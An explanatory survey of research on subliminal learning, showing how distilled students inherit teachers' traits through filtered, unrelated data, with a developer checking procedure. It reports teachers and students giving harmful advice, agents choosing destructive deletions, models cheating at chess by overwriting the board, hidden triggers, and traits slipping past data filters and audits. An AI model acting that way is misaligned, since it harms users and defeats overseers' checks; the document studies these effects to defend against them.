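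The experiment worked unevenly with Qwen2.5-7B. Students of teachers told to love eagles, pandas or phoenixes named those animals more often than the control did, but students of teachers told to love dogs, elephants or tigers named them less often. The effect was larger for politicians. A Qwen control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, while the student of a teacher told to love him named him in about 78%. Google's Gemma showed a smaller effect than Qwen, and Ministral, from the French company Mistral, showed almost none. Training on chess moves generally transferred the preferences less well than training on numbers.

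### Harmful advice from harmless answers

A liking for owls does no damage, so Askin and colleagues tested whether harmful behaviour passes on in the same way. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 4,100 harmful answers of one kind, such as bad medical advice, and used the result as a teacher. (Narrow training of this sort tends to make a model harmful on other subjects too, which researchers call emergent misalignment.)

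The teacher then answered 240 everyday requests on 29 topics, five times each. A separate judge model scored every answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and for alignment, meaning how safe, truthful and helpful it was. Only answers that scored at least 60 on both went into the training set. The students started as copies of the original Llama. For on-policy distillation, they answered the same requests themselves.

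The misalignment rate is the share of a student's answers to test questions that scored below 30 for alignment but above 50 for coherence. Llama began at 6.7%, and four teachers averaged 83.3%. Askin and colleagues also replaced the everyday requests with 7,500 mathematics problems. "Gap closed" is calculated from their figures.

| Signal | Everyday requests | Gap closed | Mathematics | Gap closed |
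|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 57.6% | 66% | 25.6% | 25% |
| On-policy | 67.2% | 79% | 24.5% | 23% |
| Full probabilities | 71.5% | 85% | 31.8% | 33% |

For full probabilities with mathematics, the paper reports 31.8% from a run on 7,500 problems and 28.0% from a run on 2,000. Most of the difference is due to one teacher, trained on harmful sports advice, whose students scored 38.8% in the larger run and 26.8% in the smaller.

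The rates for these four teachers and their students are high because the test questions were of the kinds the teachers had been trained on. Across all twelve kinds of harmful training and all twelve kinds of test question, the Llama teachers averaged 52.1%. Their students averaged 29.8% when trained on text, 41.2% when trained on-policy and 39.9% when trained on full probabilities. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model gave similar results.

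The everyday requests are more closely related to the trait than random numbers are. Like the test questions, they call for advice, tutoring, critiques and summaries, and an answer that scores 60 for alignment may still be poor. Some of the students' bad advice could therefore be ordinary imitation of mediocre advice.

That can't explain the result when the students trained on the mathematics dataset's own reference solutions and the teacher supplied only its probabilities. The misalignment rate still rose to 21.8%, more than three times Llama's original rate. The original Llama is a fair control here because a student trained on the probabilities of its own starting model would already match them, so it wouldn't change.

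### Why filtering the student's text did not help

In on-policy distillation, the student sometimes writes a harmful answer by chance. A misaligned teacher may grade that answer highly, and training would then make similar answers more common. If misalignment passed to the student only in this way, removing the harmful answers before each update would stop the transfer.

Askin and colleagues tried this with the same judge, which removed 15–20% of the students' answers. It made almost no difference to the misalignment rate after three passes through the data:

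| Student | Unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 39.3% | 39.6% |
| Qwen | 36.8% | 37.6% |
| OLMo | 34.4% | 33.8% |

The filter removes some text, but the teacher still grades the text that remains. As an invented example, suppose the student writes "You could ask a pharmacist" and gives "could" a probability of 0.3, while the teacher gives it 0.5. The reward is ln(0.5 / 0.3), or about 0.51, so training makes "could" more likely. The sentence is harmless, so a filter would keep it, but the teacher's harmful training may have caused the difference between the two probabilities. Many small corrections like this make the student more like the teacher overall.

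### Separating the teacher from the data

In text distillation, the teacher both writes the data and provides the target, so an experimenter can't tell which matters. In probability distillation, one model can write the text while another supplies the probabilities. Askin and colleagues used this to pair two misaligned Qwen models, one trained on harmful medical tutoring and the other on harmful sports summaries. The last four columns give the student's misalignment rate on four kinds of question.

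| Model supplying probabilities | Model that wrote the text | Medical tutoring | Sports summaries | Medical advice | Finance tutoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical tutoring | Medical tutoring | 65.2% | 25.8% | 74.8% | 45.2% |
| Medical tutoring | Sports summaries | 61.5% | 26.5% | 76.0% | 42.8% |
| Sports summaries | Medical tutoring | 5.0% | 19.5% | 20.8% | 5.8% |
| Sports summaries | Sports summaries | 8.5% | 24.5% | 22.2% | 10.5% |

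The results changed completely with the model that supplied the probabilities, but hardly at all with the model that wrote the text. Text from a different model family worked nearly as well. With a Qwen teacher supplying the probabilities, the student's average rate was 62.4% on text by Qwen, 59.9% on text by OLMo and 58.9% on text by Llama.

Askin and colleagues conclude that the teacher determines which harmful behaviour the student acquires, and the data determines how much of it the student acquires. Mathematics data passed on less, even though it contained 6.25 times as many answers and the training took about twice as many steps. They suggest that mathematical solutions have fewer places where a harmful model and a harmless model would write different words.

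### Reversing the damage with an aligned teacher

The same process can remove a trait. Askin and colleagues distilled the original, aligned model into misaligned students using everyday requests. All three signals brought the students' misalignment rate close to that of the original model.

They then made the task harder by choosing 800 of the harmful answers that had misaligned the student. The student trained on this text again, but with the aligned model's probabilities as the target.

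| Model | Misaligned student | After everyday requests | After harmful text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 75.3% | 0.4% | 3.3% |
| Qwen | 70.1% | 0.6% | 0.4% |

Harmful teachers passed on only part of their behaviour, whereas the aligned teacher restored almost all of its own. Askin and colleagues think this may be because the models had received extensive safety training before the brief harmful training. If so, the repair may work less well on a trait a model acquired early or over a long period. The repair also requires a model the developer already trusts, such as the one the student started from.

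### Agents that delete files or cheat

In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) studied agents, which are models that act by giving commands to other software. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama teacher on 150 tasks where the right response was to delete something, such as a file containing malicious code. The teacher then wrote 400 plans for 60 harmless tasks, such as generating a report. A filter discarded every plan that matched one of 25 patterns for words like "delete", "wipe" and "discard" or that named a destructive tool. In three runs, it left 64, 245 and 127 plans for training the student.

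The test had 100 ambiguous tasks, such as handling an account with unusual login activity, where the agent could delete something or choose to archive, suspend or flag it instead. Dang and colleagues trained two kinds of control student. One kind learned from a teacher trained on random harmless tasks. The other learned from a teacher trained on the same 150 tasks as the deleting teacher, but with each deletion replaced by a reversible action.

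| Model | Destructive first action, plan only | Destructive first action, step by step | Tasks ending in destruction, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Control, random tasks | 16.4% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Control, reversible actions | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of deleting teacher | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

The controls show that comparing a student only with the untrained model would be misleading, because training on short plans teaches a student to act at once, sometimes destructively. When the agents could investigate before acting, the controls' first actions were almost as safe as the untrained model's. The deleting teacher's student still chose a destructive first action 20 percentage points more often than the reversible-action control did.

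The size of the effect is uncertain. Three training runs that differed only in their random seeds gave rates of 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8% on the plan-only test. An earlier abstract of *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* reported a rate of 100%, against a 5% baseline, on a test with only 20 tasks.

Ordinary tests would not have revealed the problem. The student scored 73.2% on school mathematics, compared with 70.4% for the untrained model, and lost less than three points on general knowledge. When a task's instructions explicitly prohibited destruction, students almost always avoided it.

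A tendency to cheat can also pass from teacher to student. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) altered a teacher's internal activations so that it cheated at chess, for example by overwriting the board. Students trained only on number sequences the teacher generated tried to cheat in 58.3% of games. The untrained model did so in 10.9%, and no control did so in more than 7.3%.

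They also trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a request contained a woman's name. Its student, trained on numbers, answered in French for 23.5% of such requests and never for requests with men's names. Dang and colleagues found no such transfer when they trained a teacher to delete only after a trigger phrase, though that teacher had learned the rule imperfectly. A student can therefore sometimes inherit a hidden trigger, and a test that doesn't include the trigger would not detect it.

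### How much of a teacher's weakness passes on

Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) varied the strength of the teacher's trait in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*. They used a method called steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's activations while it writes:

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

Here *h* is the activation and *v* is the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and on harmless prompts. A negative α makes the model refuse less. They steered teachers to different degrees, had each answer the same harmless prompts, and trained a student on each set of answers. The transfer ratio is

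τ = (student's failure rate − control student's) / (steered teacher's failure rate − unsteered teacher's)

The failure rate is the share of 100 harmful requests that the model answers. The ratio τ is the gap closed, calculated with a matched control. It is 0 when there is no transfer and 1 when transfer is complete.

| α | Llama-2 teacher | Qwen2.5 teacher | Llama-2 student | Qwen2.5 student | Llama-2 τ | Qwen2.5 τ |
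|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (control) | 1% | 4% | 2% | 6% | | |
| −0.10 | 14% | 23% | 1% | 12% | −0.08 | 0.32 |
| −0.15 | 45% | 59% | 5% | 25% | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| −0.20 | 94% | 83% | 25% | 41% | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| −0.25 | 97% | 92% | 33% | 60% | 0.32 | 0.61 |

The Llama-2 student stayed almost as safe as its control until the teacher had lost nearly all its refusals, while the Qwen student became steadily less safe. A developer therefore can't assume that a mildly compromised teacher is harmless, or apply a ratio measured on one model to another. Konig and colleagues didn't test steering in a random direction, so some of the effect may come simply from disturbing the teacher. The 60% for the last Qwen student is based on only 100 requests, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 69%.

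### From numbers to pictures

A trait can also appear in a kind of output that the training never involved. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained student copies of Qwen3-VL on 100,000 number sequences from teachers told to love a particular animal, colour or style. They then put each student into an image generator, where it replaced the original Qwen3-VL that interprets the written prompt.

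With the prompt "A spotted animal.", the student of a teacher with a preference for leopards produced leopards 9.4 percentage points more often than the original model did. For other animals, the increases were about 4 to 9 points on selected prompts. Several of these increases are only just distinguishable from chance, and colours and art styles barely changed.

Students often picked up the subject of a teacher's preference but not whether the teacher loved or hated it. When asked in text which animal they loved, students of a cat-loving teacher named a cat in 42% of answers and students of a cat-hating teacher in 39%, compared with 8% for the original model. But students of a teacher that loved the colour crimson named it as their favourite far more often than students of a teacher that hated it.

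Amjith and colleagues also looked for the trait in the student's weights. For each of 12,688 English words, they found the direction in the original model's activations that represents it, and measured how strongly the student's weight changes pointed that way:

*s*(*w*) = Σₘ ‖τ̂*w*ᵀ Δ*W*ₘ‖²

Here τ̂*w* is the direction for word *w* and Δ*W*ₘ is the change to weight table *m*. The trait ranked first for 24 of 30 students and in the top ten for all 30. Even colour traits were detectable, though they had hardly affected the pictures.

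This works for traits that amount to a single word. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) also reports detecting such traits almost perfectly in trained students, but the same checks failed to detect a learned behaviour.

### Why screening the data is not enough

In these experiments, either a filter had already removed anything that openly expressed the trait, or the prompts gave the trait no occasion to appear. Closer inspection of the data finds little trace of it. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish a biased teacher's numbers from the control's, and it scored 0.53, where guessing would score 0.5. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) examined a model's activations as it read such data and found no sign of the teacher's preferred animal.

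Dang and colleagues asked a language model to flag any plan that even hinted at deletion. It caught all five destructive plans the researchers had written without the filtered words, but flagged only one of the plans that had passed the filter. Students trained without that plan chose destruction first 41.8% of the time, no less often than before.

The researchers suspect that the filter may help to carry the trait. It removed 39–84% of the deleting teacher's plans, and which tasks survived could contain information, even though each surviving plan is harmless. This can't be the only route, because the filter removed few of the larger models' plans and the trait still passed.

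Rewriting the data isn't a dependable defence either. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites experiments in which traits still passed to students after faithful paraphrasing, and even when the text contradicted those traits. Tang and colleagues replaced every number in a teacher's sequences with a random draw from the numbers the teacher tended to write first, and students still showed 40–92% of the effect.

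A more targeted approach, data attribution, estimates which training examples caused a behaviour so that the developer can drop them. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) found that a tenth of the examples only sometimes accounted for much of the effect. Filtering out individual tokens where teachers with different traits would diverge worked better. But this requires comparison teachers, and therefore some idea of which trait to look for.

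Some training methods involve no teacher-written text to screen. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) found that a biased model can influence a student just by choosing which of two answers is better. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge's hidden trait passed to a student that trained only on its own answers and the judge's scores.

### How artificial these teachers are

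No developer would knowingly use most of these teachers. Researchers told them to think about owls all the time, fine-tuned them on thousands of harmful answers, or altered their activations until they stopped refusing. Real teachers presumably have weaker and less uniform faults, and the Llama-2 results suggest that a weaker fault may have no measurable effect on the student. Dubiński and colleagues describe the traits they tested as artificial proxies for the traits that worry them, such as a hidden loyalty to a person or government.

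The students are also unusual in that they nearly always start from the same base model as the teacher, which favours transfer, and most train with LoRA. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that the effect depends on LoRA, though *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found it with full training too. Askin and colleagues mention a more realistic case from earlier research, in which a model learned to cheat on its training tasks in a production setting. Removing the cheating episodes from its data didn't prevent misalignment in the next model trained on it.

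These studies therefore establish that harmless-looking data can pass on harmful traits, but not how often it happens in commercial distillation.

### A checking procedure

Checking for traits requires testing the models as well as the data:

1. **Audit the teacher before using it.** Its trait is usually stronger than the student's and so easier to find. At α = −0.15, the Llama-2 teacher answered 45% of harmful requests and its student only 5%. The audit should cover behaviour the teacher isn't meant to teach, and any model that grades or selects the data.
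2. **Train a matched control student.** It needs the same starting model, prompts, number of examples and settings, with answers from a trusted model in place of the teacher's. The original base model is one candidate. If its answers differ in length or format, the developer should match those too, since format alone raised destructive choices in the agent study.
3. **Repeat the training with several random seeds.** A developer who happened to train only the 8.8% agent student would have seen a much smaller problem than one who trained the 59.8% student.
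4. **Test outside the training task.** One Qwen student gave harmful answers to 87.5% of medical advice questions but only 4.5% of requests for sports summaries. Tests should therefore vary the type of request as well as the topic, and include ambiguous situations in which nothing forbids the harmful choice. They should also cover related traits, which students sometimes acquire according to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026).
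5. **Test the version that customers will use.** *Audit at the Precision You Deploy* (2026) found that storing a student's weights less precisely changed a preference it had learned subliminally.

Detecting a small difference between a student and its control takes many prompts. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 5% failure rate from a control's 2%, a developer needs about 600 independent prompts for each student. If the student is worse than its control, filtering the same data again is unlikely to fix it, so it is better to change the teacher or distil a trusted model into the student, and then repeat the tests.

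## Why unrelated data carries traits, and whether a different base model prevents it

The first theory of subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues published alongside their original experiments, depends on the teacher and student having the same starting weights. Starting the student from a different base model than the teacher's therefore looks like a simple defence against hidden traits.

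### A small step from the same starting point

Suppose training has moved the teacher's weights a small distance, Δₜ, from that starting point. Its outputs on any input have then changed by about *J*Δₜ, where *J* is a table of slopes that records how strongly each output depends on each weight. If the student trains to match the new outputs by reducing the squared error, its first step is

Δₛ = η*J*ᵀ*J*Δₜ

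where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. The overlap between the two movements is

Δₜ · Δₛ = η‖*J*Δₜ‖²

which can't be negative because it is a squared length. A small enough step towards the teacher's outputs therefore never takes the student further from the teacher's weights, whatever the inputs are about.

An invented model with two weights, *u* and *v*, shows how this could transfer a fondness for owls. The teacher and student both start with the two weights at zero. The model's number output is *u* + 2*v*, and its fondness for owls is 3*u* + *v*. Training the teacher to like owls moves its weights to (0.3, 0.1), which raises its fondness for owls to 1 and also changes its number output to 0.5. The student trains only on the number output. The smallest weight change that brings its output to 0.5 moves its weights to (0.1, 0.2), which also raises its fondness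 for owls to 0.5. In a separately trained model, the fondness for owls might be 2*u* − *v* instead, and the same weight change would leave it at zero.

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between independently initialized models, as the theory would suggest. But their proof covers a single training step, and real training takes many. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tests whether the overlap lasts. The experiment used a small digit-reading network with three extra outputs that had no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to read digits, while the student started from the same initial weights as the teacher and learned only to match its three extra outputs on images of random noise. Over 100 runs, students that had never trained on a real digit read an average of 55% of them correctly, compared with about 10% for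 guessing.

At each step, Kitkana and Arora compared the direction of the student's training with the direction that would most improve its digit reading. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.0075, but it was positive on 78% of the steps. When they removed the overlapping part of each step, accuracy fell to 10%, while the student matched the extra outputs just as well as before. In this network, a tiny but persistent overlap accounted for nearly all of the effect. Removing it isn't a practical defence, because it requires knowing which trait to look for. A milder defence that only weakened the overlap early in training left accuracy at 49%.

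### Steering vectors

A language model has billions of weights, so knowing that a student has moved closer to its teacher isn't enough to tell what it has learned. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose that the student mostly learns one vector. Telling a model to love cats shifts its activations in roughly the same direction whatever the request, so the instruction works much like adding a steering vector. A student trained on numbers generated by that model learns a similar shift.

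They measured the two shifts separately:

- The teacher's vector is the average difference between the original model's activations with the instruction to love cats and with a neutral instruction.
- The student's vector is the average difference between the trained student's activations and the original model's, both with the neutral instruction.

Both averages come from requests to continue number sequences. As students trained, their vectors aligned more closely with their teachers' vectors. For a control student trained on ordinary numbers, the cosine similarity stayed at about 0.1.

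Blank and colleagues tested whether the teacher's vector was enough by adding it to the original model in place of the instruction. Students trained on the resulting numbers still acquired the preference. When the researchers kept the instruction but removed the vector, almost none of the preference transferred. Adding the student's vector to the original model made the model express the preference much more often, though with Qwen this didn't fully reproduce the effect of training. Removing that vector from the student eliminated only slightly more than half of the student's preference.

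The theory also suggests why some traits transfer and others don't. For each of 16 animals, Blank and colleagues measured how well steering with the teacher's vector could make the original Qwen model prefer that animal, then trained a student on numbers from a teacher told to love it. The steering effect and the student's preference had a correlation of 0.752. Both steering and subliminal learning failed completely for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs. For peacocks, steering worked well, but the student showed the preference only after ten passes through the data instead of two.

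It is less clear how much steering adds to simpler predictors. Tang and colleagues compared 102 teachers that all preferred dogs, and found that teachers with more effective steering vectors had students with stronger preferences. The link disappeared once they accounted for how strongly each teacher itself preferred dogs, which is easier to measure. But they compared teachers with the same trait, so their result doesn't contradict the finding about which traits transfer.

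Students also learned random vectors that had no recognizable effect on a model's output. A student can therefore copy its teacher's internal shift without showing any trait. The trait appears only if the shift produces it in the student, which a different base model might prevent.

Blank and colleagues tested this with Qwen and OLMo, an open model from another family. They had each model write while it had a particular trait, then checked whether steering either model with its own vector for that trait made the text easier for it to predict. Steering usually helped when the same model had written the text. But OLMo's vectors made Qwen's numbers harder for OLMo to predict, and had no effect on ordinary text by Qwen. They conclude that the numbers reflect model-specific effects of the vector. This evidence is indirect because they didn't train either model on the other's numbers in this test.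 Two versions of OLMo did predict each other's text better with steering, so switching to a closely related model may offer little protection.

A result in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* is hard to reconcile with the single-vector account. Students of steered teachers changed in the direction of the teacher's steering vector, most clearly at the layer where the researchers had added it. Students of teachers that had only a system prompt showed no similar change in a matching direction, although their preferences changed at least as much.

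The two teams may disagree partly because they used different vectors. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* used activations from requests such as "Tell me about cats", whereas Blank and colleagues measured the shift that the system prompt caused while the model continued numbers. But the first team also tried training a single vector on the prompted teachers' numbers, and that didn't reproduce the preference, which a difference in measurement doesn't explain. A single vector probably explains much of the effect in some models and less in others.

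### Accidental links between numbers and animals

A model that favors cats might write more nines because people say that cats have nine lives. If such links carried the trait, another model trained on the same sayings could pick it up, but it probably couldn't if the links were accidents of one model's weights.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* tested whether transfer depends on meaningful or accidental links by adding random noise to a model's weights and using the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. Noise should weaken meaningful links and create more accidental ones. Transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. This is good evidence that accidental links play a part, although it doesn't rule out meaningful ones.

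Other explanations concern particular tokens. Two tokens are "entangled" if raising the probability of one also raises the probability of the other, as may happen with "owl" and "087". Blank and colleagues describe later research in which traits still transferred when training used only tokens that weren't entangled. That research traced the signal to "divergence tokens", the positions where teachers with different preferences would choose different next tokens. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, hiding those tokens during training eliminated the effect. Locating the signal in divergence tokens doesn't explain how the student turns it into a preference. It is compatible with the steering account, since a vector could make the teacher choose one number over another.

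### Students that acquire a related trait

If the student learns a direction in its activations, it might also acquire other traits that lie in a similar direction. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* measured this for 30 colours, 30 cities and 30 animals, with additional tests on trees. For a teacher with trait *z*, the effect on another trait *z*′ is

SL(*z*, *z*′) = average of log(*p*ₐ / *p*ᵦ)

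where *p*ₐ and *p*ᵦ are the probabilities that the student answers *z*′ after and before training. The average is over ten questions such as "What's your favorite color?"

Related traits tended to rise together. In 678 of 900 tests (75%), a trait other than the teacher's gained the most. In 508 of them, a trait from the teacher's own group, such as a similar colour, gained more than the teacher's trait did. In the most striking case, the teacher was told to love vermilion. Its student was about 54,000 times as likely as a control student to answer "red" (a difference of 10.89 nats in log probability) and about 500 times as likely to answer "scarlet", but only 17% more likely to answer "vermilion". These ratios exaggerate the change in behaviour when the original probability is tiny, but a developer who tested only for vermilion would have seen little change.

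The same method supports the steering account over the entanglement account. The researchers steered a model with each teacher's vector and recorded how much each possible answer gained. Across twelve settings, these gains had correlations of 0.35 to 0.81 with what students acquired, compared with −0.13 to 0.44 for measures based on entangled tokens.

Traits grouped in broadly similar ways across five models from four families, so which traits are related seems to vary less between models than which numbers go with each trait. However, every student had the same base model as its teacher.

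### Transfer between different base models

Tang and colleagues tested the need for a shared starting point directly, and found that traits can transfer without one. They mostly used Pythia, a family of small open models with versions that differ in their initial weights or in the order of their training data. (Three released versions that were supposed to have different initial weights turned out to have the same ones, so the researchers trained replacements.)

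For text distillation, each teacher learned to complete sentences such as "My favorite animal is the" with a particular animal. The teacher then continued lists of random numbers, and a student trained on 10,000 of the results. Control students trained on numbers from the teacher's base model, before it learned the preference. The table shows how often a student gave the animal a higher probability than every control did. The last column is the median rise in that probability, in percentage points, among the students that exceeded every control.

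| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median rise among them |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| Same initial weights, different training text | 37% | 2.1 |
| Different initial weights, same training text | 48% | 3.4 |
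| Both different | 37% | 2.5 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo, different architectures | 14% | 2.5 |

The cross-architecture result is too large to explain by chance. In 774 runs, the student beat every control, and chance alone would have produced more than 229 such runs only 5% of the time. But most cross-architecture students didn't beat every control, and the median rise of 2.5 points covers only those that did, so the typical effect was smaller. Occasionally the effect was large. One Pythia student gained 61 points from a teacher with different initial weights and a different data order.

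Initial weights also mattered less consistently than the theory suggests. In Pythia, sharing initial weights helped more than sharing the data order, but in OLMo, sharing the training text helped at least as much as sharing initial weights. Two models can apparently develop some of the same links between animals and numbers in more than one way.

Using a different base model did not consistently prevent traits from transferring in probability distillation. Tang and colleagues trained teachers on thousands of ordinary-looking documents that mentioned in passing how much people love bears. The students wrote their own continuations of unrelated text, a filter removed any that mentioned animals, and the teacher supplied its full next-token distribution for the rest. The preference for bears transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, including between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. In 13 of those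 pairs, the teacher had a stronger effect than one with the student's own base model.

Much of this transfer is easier to explain than the transfer through numbers. Although the text never mentioned bears, the student trained on the teacher's probability for "bear" at every position. In a variation that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, excluding 43 animal-name tokens from the loss sharply reduced the transfer between copies of the same model and almost eliminated it between a small Pythia teacher and a larger student. A developer could use the same approach against a known preference that involves a short list of names, but it would be much harder to list the tokens that express a tendency to give harmful advice.

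### The number-frequency test

The trait could be in the order of the teacher's numbers, in how they relate to the prompt, or simply in how often the teacher writes each one. Tang and colleagues separated the last possibility from the others:

1. They recorded the first number in each of the teacher's 10,000 responses and counted how often each appeared.
2. They took responses to the same kind of prompts from a base model that had never learned the preference.
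3. They replaced every number in those responses with a random draw from the teacher's frequencies.
4. They trained a student on the result.

The randomly drawn sequences had no meaningful order and no connection to their prompts. In one Pythia model, the control student gave "dog" a probability of 1.1%. The student trained on the teacher's real numbers gave it 73.0%, and the student trained on the random draws gave it 45.9%. The random draws therefore kept (45.9 − 1.1) / (73.0 − 1.1), or 62%, of the effect. The 40–92% given earlier is the range across four animals and three Pythia models.

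The preference depended on which numbers were frequent. When the researchers assigned the same frequencies to different numbers, the preference fell nearly to the control's level in five of six comparisons. The comparison favours the random draws in one respect, because they had about ten numbers per response and these teachers usually wrote only one. When the random draws also had one number per response, the share for dogs fell from 62% to 29%.

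In four OLMo models, random draws kept only 5–36% of a preference for elephants. In earlier experiments on larger chat models, shuffling a teacher's numbers across all its responses, which preserves their frequencies, removed most of the effect. Some models evidently rely much more than others on the order and context of the numbers. A developer could compare number frequencies in a suspicious dataset with those from a clean model, but a match wouldn't show that the data was safe.

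### Senders and receivers

A model that is good at passing on a trait can still be bad at acquiring one. Tang and colleagues found that, in probability distillation, the 160-million-parameter Pythia model passed its preference to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion parameters but acquired little from any of them.

The researchers studied the two abilities using copies of a Pythia model saved at 13 points during its original training. They paired every copy as teacher with every copy as student. The strength of transfer was close to one number for the teacher's copy multiplied by another for the student's, with a small correction for pairs saved close together. This rule explained 95–98% of the variation in transfer strength.

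Suppose a model has a sending score of 0.9 and a receiving score of 0.1 (invented figures). If it were distilled into a copy of itself, multiplying the two scores gives a transfer of only 0.09 of the trait, and the model would look harmless. If it were distilled into a student with a receiving score of 0.8, it would pass on 0.72. This multiplication rule comes from copies of the same model at different stages, so it may not hold between unrelated models. Still, a trial that finds no transfer to one student isn't enough to clear a teacher.

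A teacher's own behaviour also doesn't fully predict what it passes to a student. When the documents about bears mentioned the preference at the beginning instead of the end, the teachers' preference for bears was about as strong, but much less of it passed to the students. Writing the documents in the first person strengthened the teachers' preference but weakened the transfer.

### Low-rank training and the choice of optimizer

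Some researchers think subliminal learning depends on how the student is trained. Most experiments use LoRA, which adds parameters in pairs of thin matrices. The width of these matrices is called the rank, and a higher rank allows more complicated changes to the model.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* reports that transfer in Qwen was strongest at a middle LoRA rank and disappeared when all the weights could change. The best rank depended on the animal (8 for cats, 64 for eagles). Transfer also depended on the system prompt. A student trained to continue numbers under a system prompt that called it ChatGPT answered "wolf" up to 98% of the time under the same prompt, but 1% under Qwen's default prompt. Tests for traits should therefore use both the training system prompt and the one customers will use.

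Blank and colleagues also found no transfer with full training. They add that transfer requires an adaptive optimizer such as Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves each weight in proportion to its slope, so a few weights with very large slopes dominate the training and the weak signal in the teacher's direction is lost.

Tang and colleagues found exceptions to both claims. With LoRA, SGD transferred preferences at least as well as AdamW, a variant of Adam, at a learning rate several hundred times higher. With full training, AdamW transferred nothing at any of eight learning rates, but SGD still transferred preferences, though less strongly. The fully trained SGD students also lost general ability. Their loss on ordinary text rose by roughly 1 to 4 nats per token, and one of the five dog students did no better than guessing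 tokens by their frequency. Full training seems to make transfer harder in these experiments without preventing it.

Failures to find transfer should be interpreted cautiously for the same reason. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* found no transfer in Llama 3.1. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* used a search to choose its training settings, and found that students of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 named their teacher's animal almost every time.

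### What a different base model buys

A different base model considerably reduces the risk for a developer who trains only on the teacher's text. In the number experiments, students with a different architecture from their teacher's beat every control about a seventh as often as students from the same model, and the median rise among those that did was about a fourteenth as large. A base model that another developer trained separately is a better choice than a different size or version from the teacher's own family, which may share training text or even initial weights with the teacher.

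The benefit of using a different base model is much less certain if the student trains on the teacher's probabilities. This uncertainty matters because Askin and colleagues found that, between models with the same base, probabilities pass on misalignment more strongly than text does.

These conclusions rest mainly on models with 160 million to 1 billion parameters that were not trained as chat assistants, and on preferences for animals, trees and colours. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability, although OLMo students showed little of this damage. All the cross-model pairs had tokenizers similar enough to compare directly. Nobody can yet infer from these experiments how much harmful behaviour would pass from a large chat model to an unrelated student. Tang and colleagues also cite reports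 of preferences passing between model families through filtered ordinary text.

A different base model may split text into different tokens from the teacher's, which makes the teacher's probabilities harder to use. It also brings traits of its own, so the matched control student should start from the same new base model. The developer can then tell which traits came from the teacher.

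## Distilling from students: losses over repeated generations

A student can serve as the next teacher, perhaps because the original teacher is too expensive to run or its owner has withdrawn it. This also happens unintentionally when a developer trains a model on web text that earlier models wrote. A student usually loses some of its teacher's ability, and over many rounds of distillation these losses may build up or level off.

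### How a sample loses rare answers

The simplest chain needs no neural network. Suppose the teacher is a table that lists the probability of each possible answer. It generates *M* answers, and the student's table records how often each one appeared. The student then generates *M* answers for the next student, and so on. An answer with probability *q* is missing from the first sample with probability

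(1 − *q*)^*M*

If a teacher gives an answer with probability *q* = 1% and the student trains on *M* = 100 of the teacher's samples, the chance that the answer never appears in them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. When that happens, the student gives the answer a probability of zero and never generates it, so no later student can learn it unless someone adds new data.

An answer that survives the first round can disappear in a later one. The chance that the 1% answer has disappeared is about 53% after two rounds, 73% after five and 84% after ten. Its average probability over many chains stays at 1%, because the chains that keep the answer tend to overuse it. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues show in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024) that such a chain eventually generates only one answer. The chance that a given answer is the one that remains equals its original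 probability, so the 1% answer has a 99% chance of eventually disappearing.

Larger samples delay the loss and move it to rarer answers. With 1,000 answers per round, the 1% answer almost always survives the first round, but an answer with a probability of 0.1% is missing 37% of the time.

A language model gives some probability even to text it has never seen, so it can sometimes produce an answer that its training data lacked. But it also adds errors, because its capacity is limited and its training is imperfect. Sampling at a low temperature removes rare answers faster than chance alone would. Probability distillation should lose fewer of them, because the student is trained to match the teacher's probabilities, including small ones such as 1%. Keeping only the teacher's most likely tokens would again remove rare answers.

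### Model collapse

Shumailov and colleagues call this kind of deterioration model collapse. In early collapse, a model loses the rare parts of the original distribution. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original and often varies much less.

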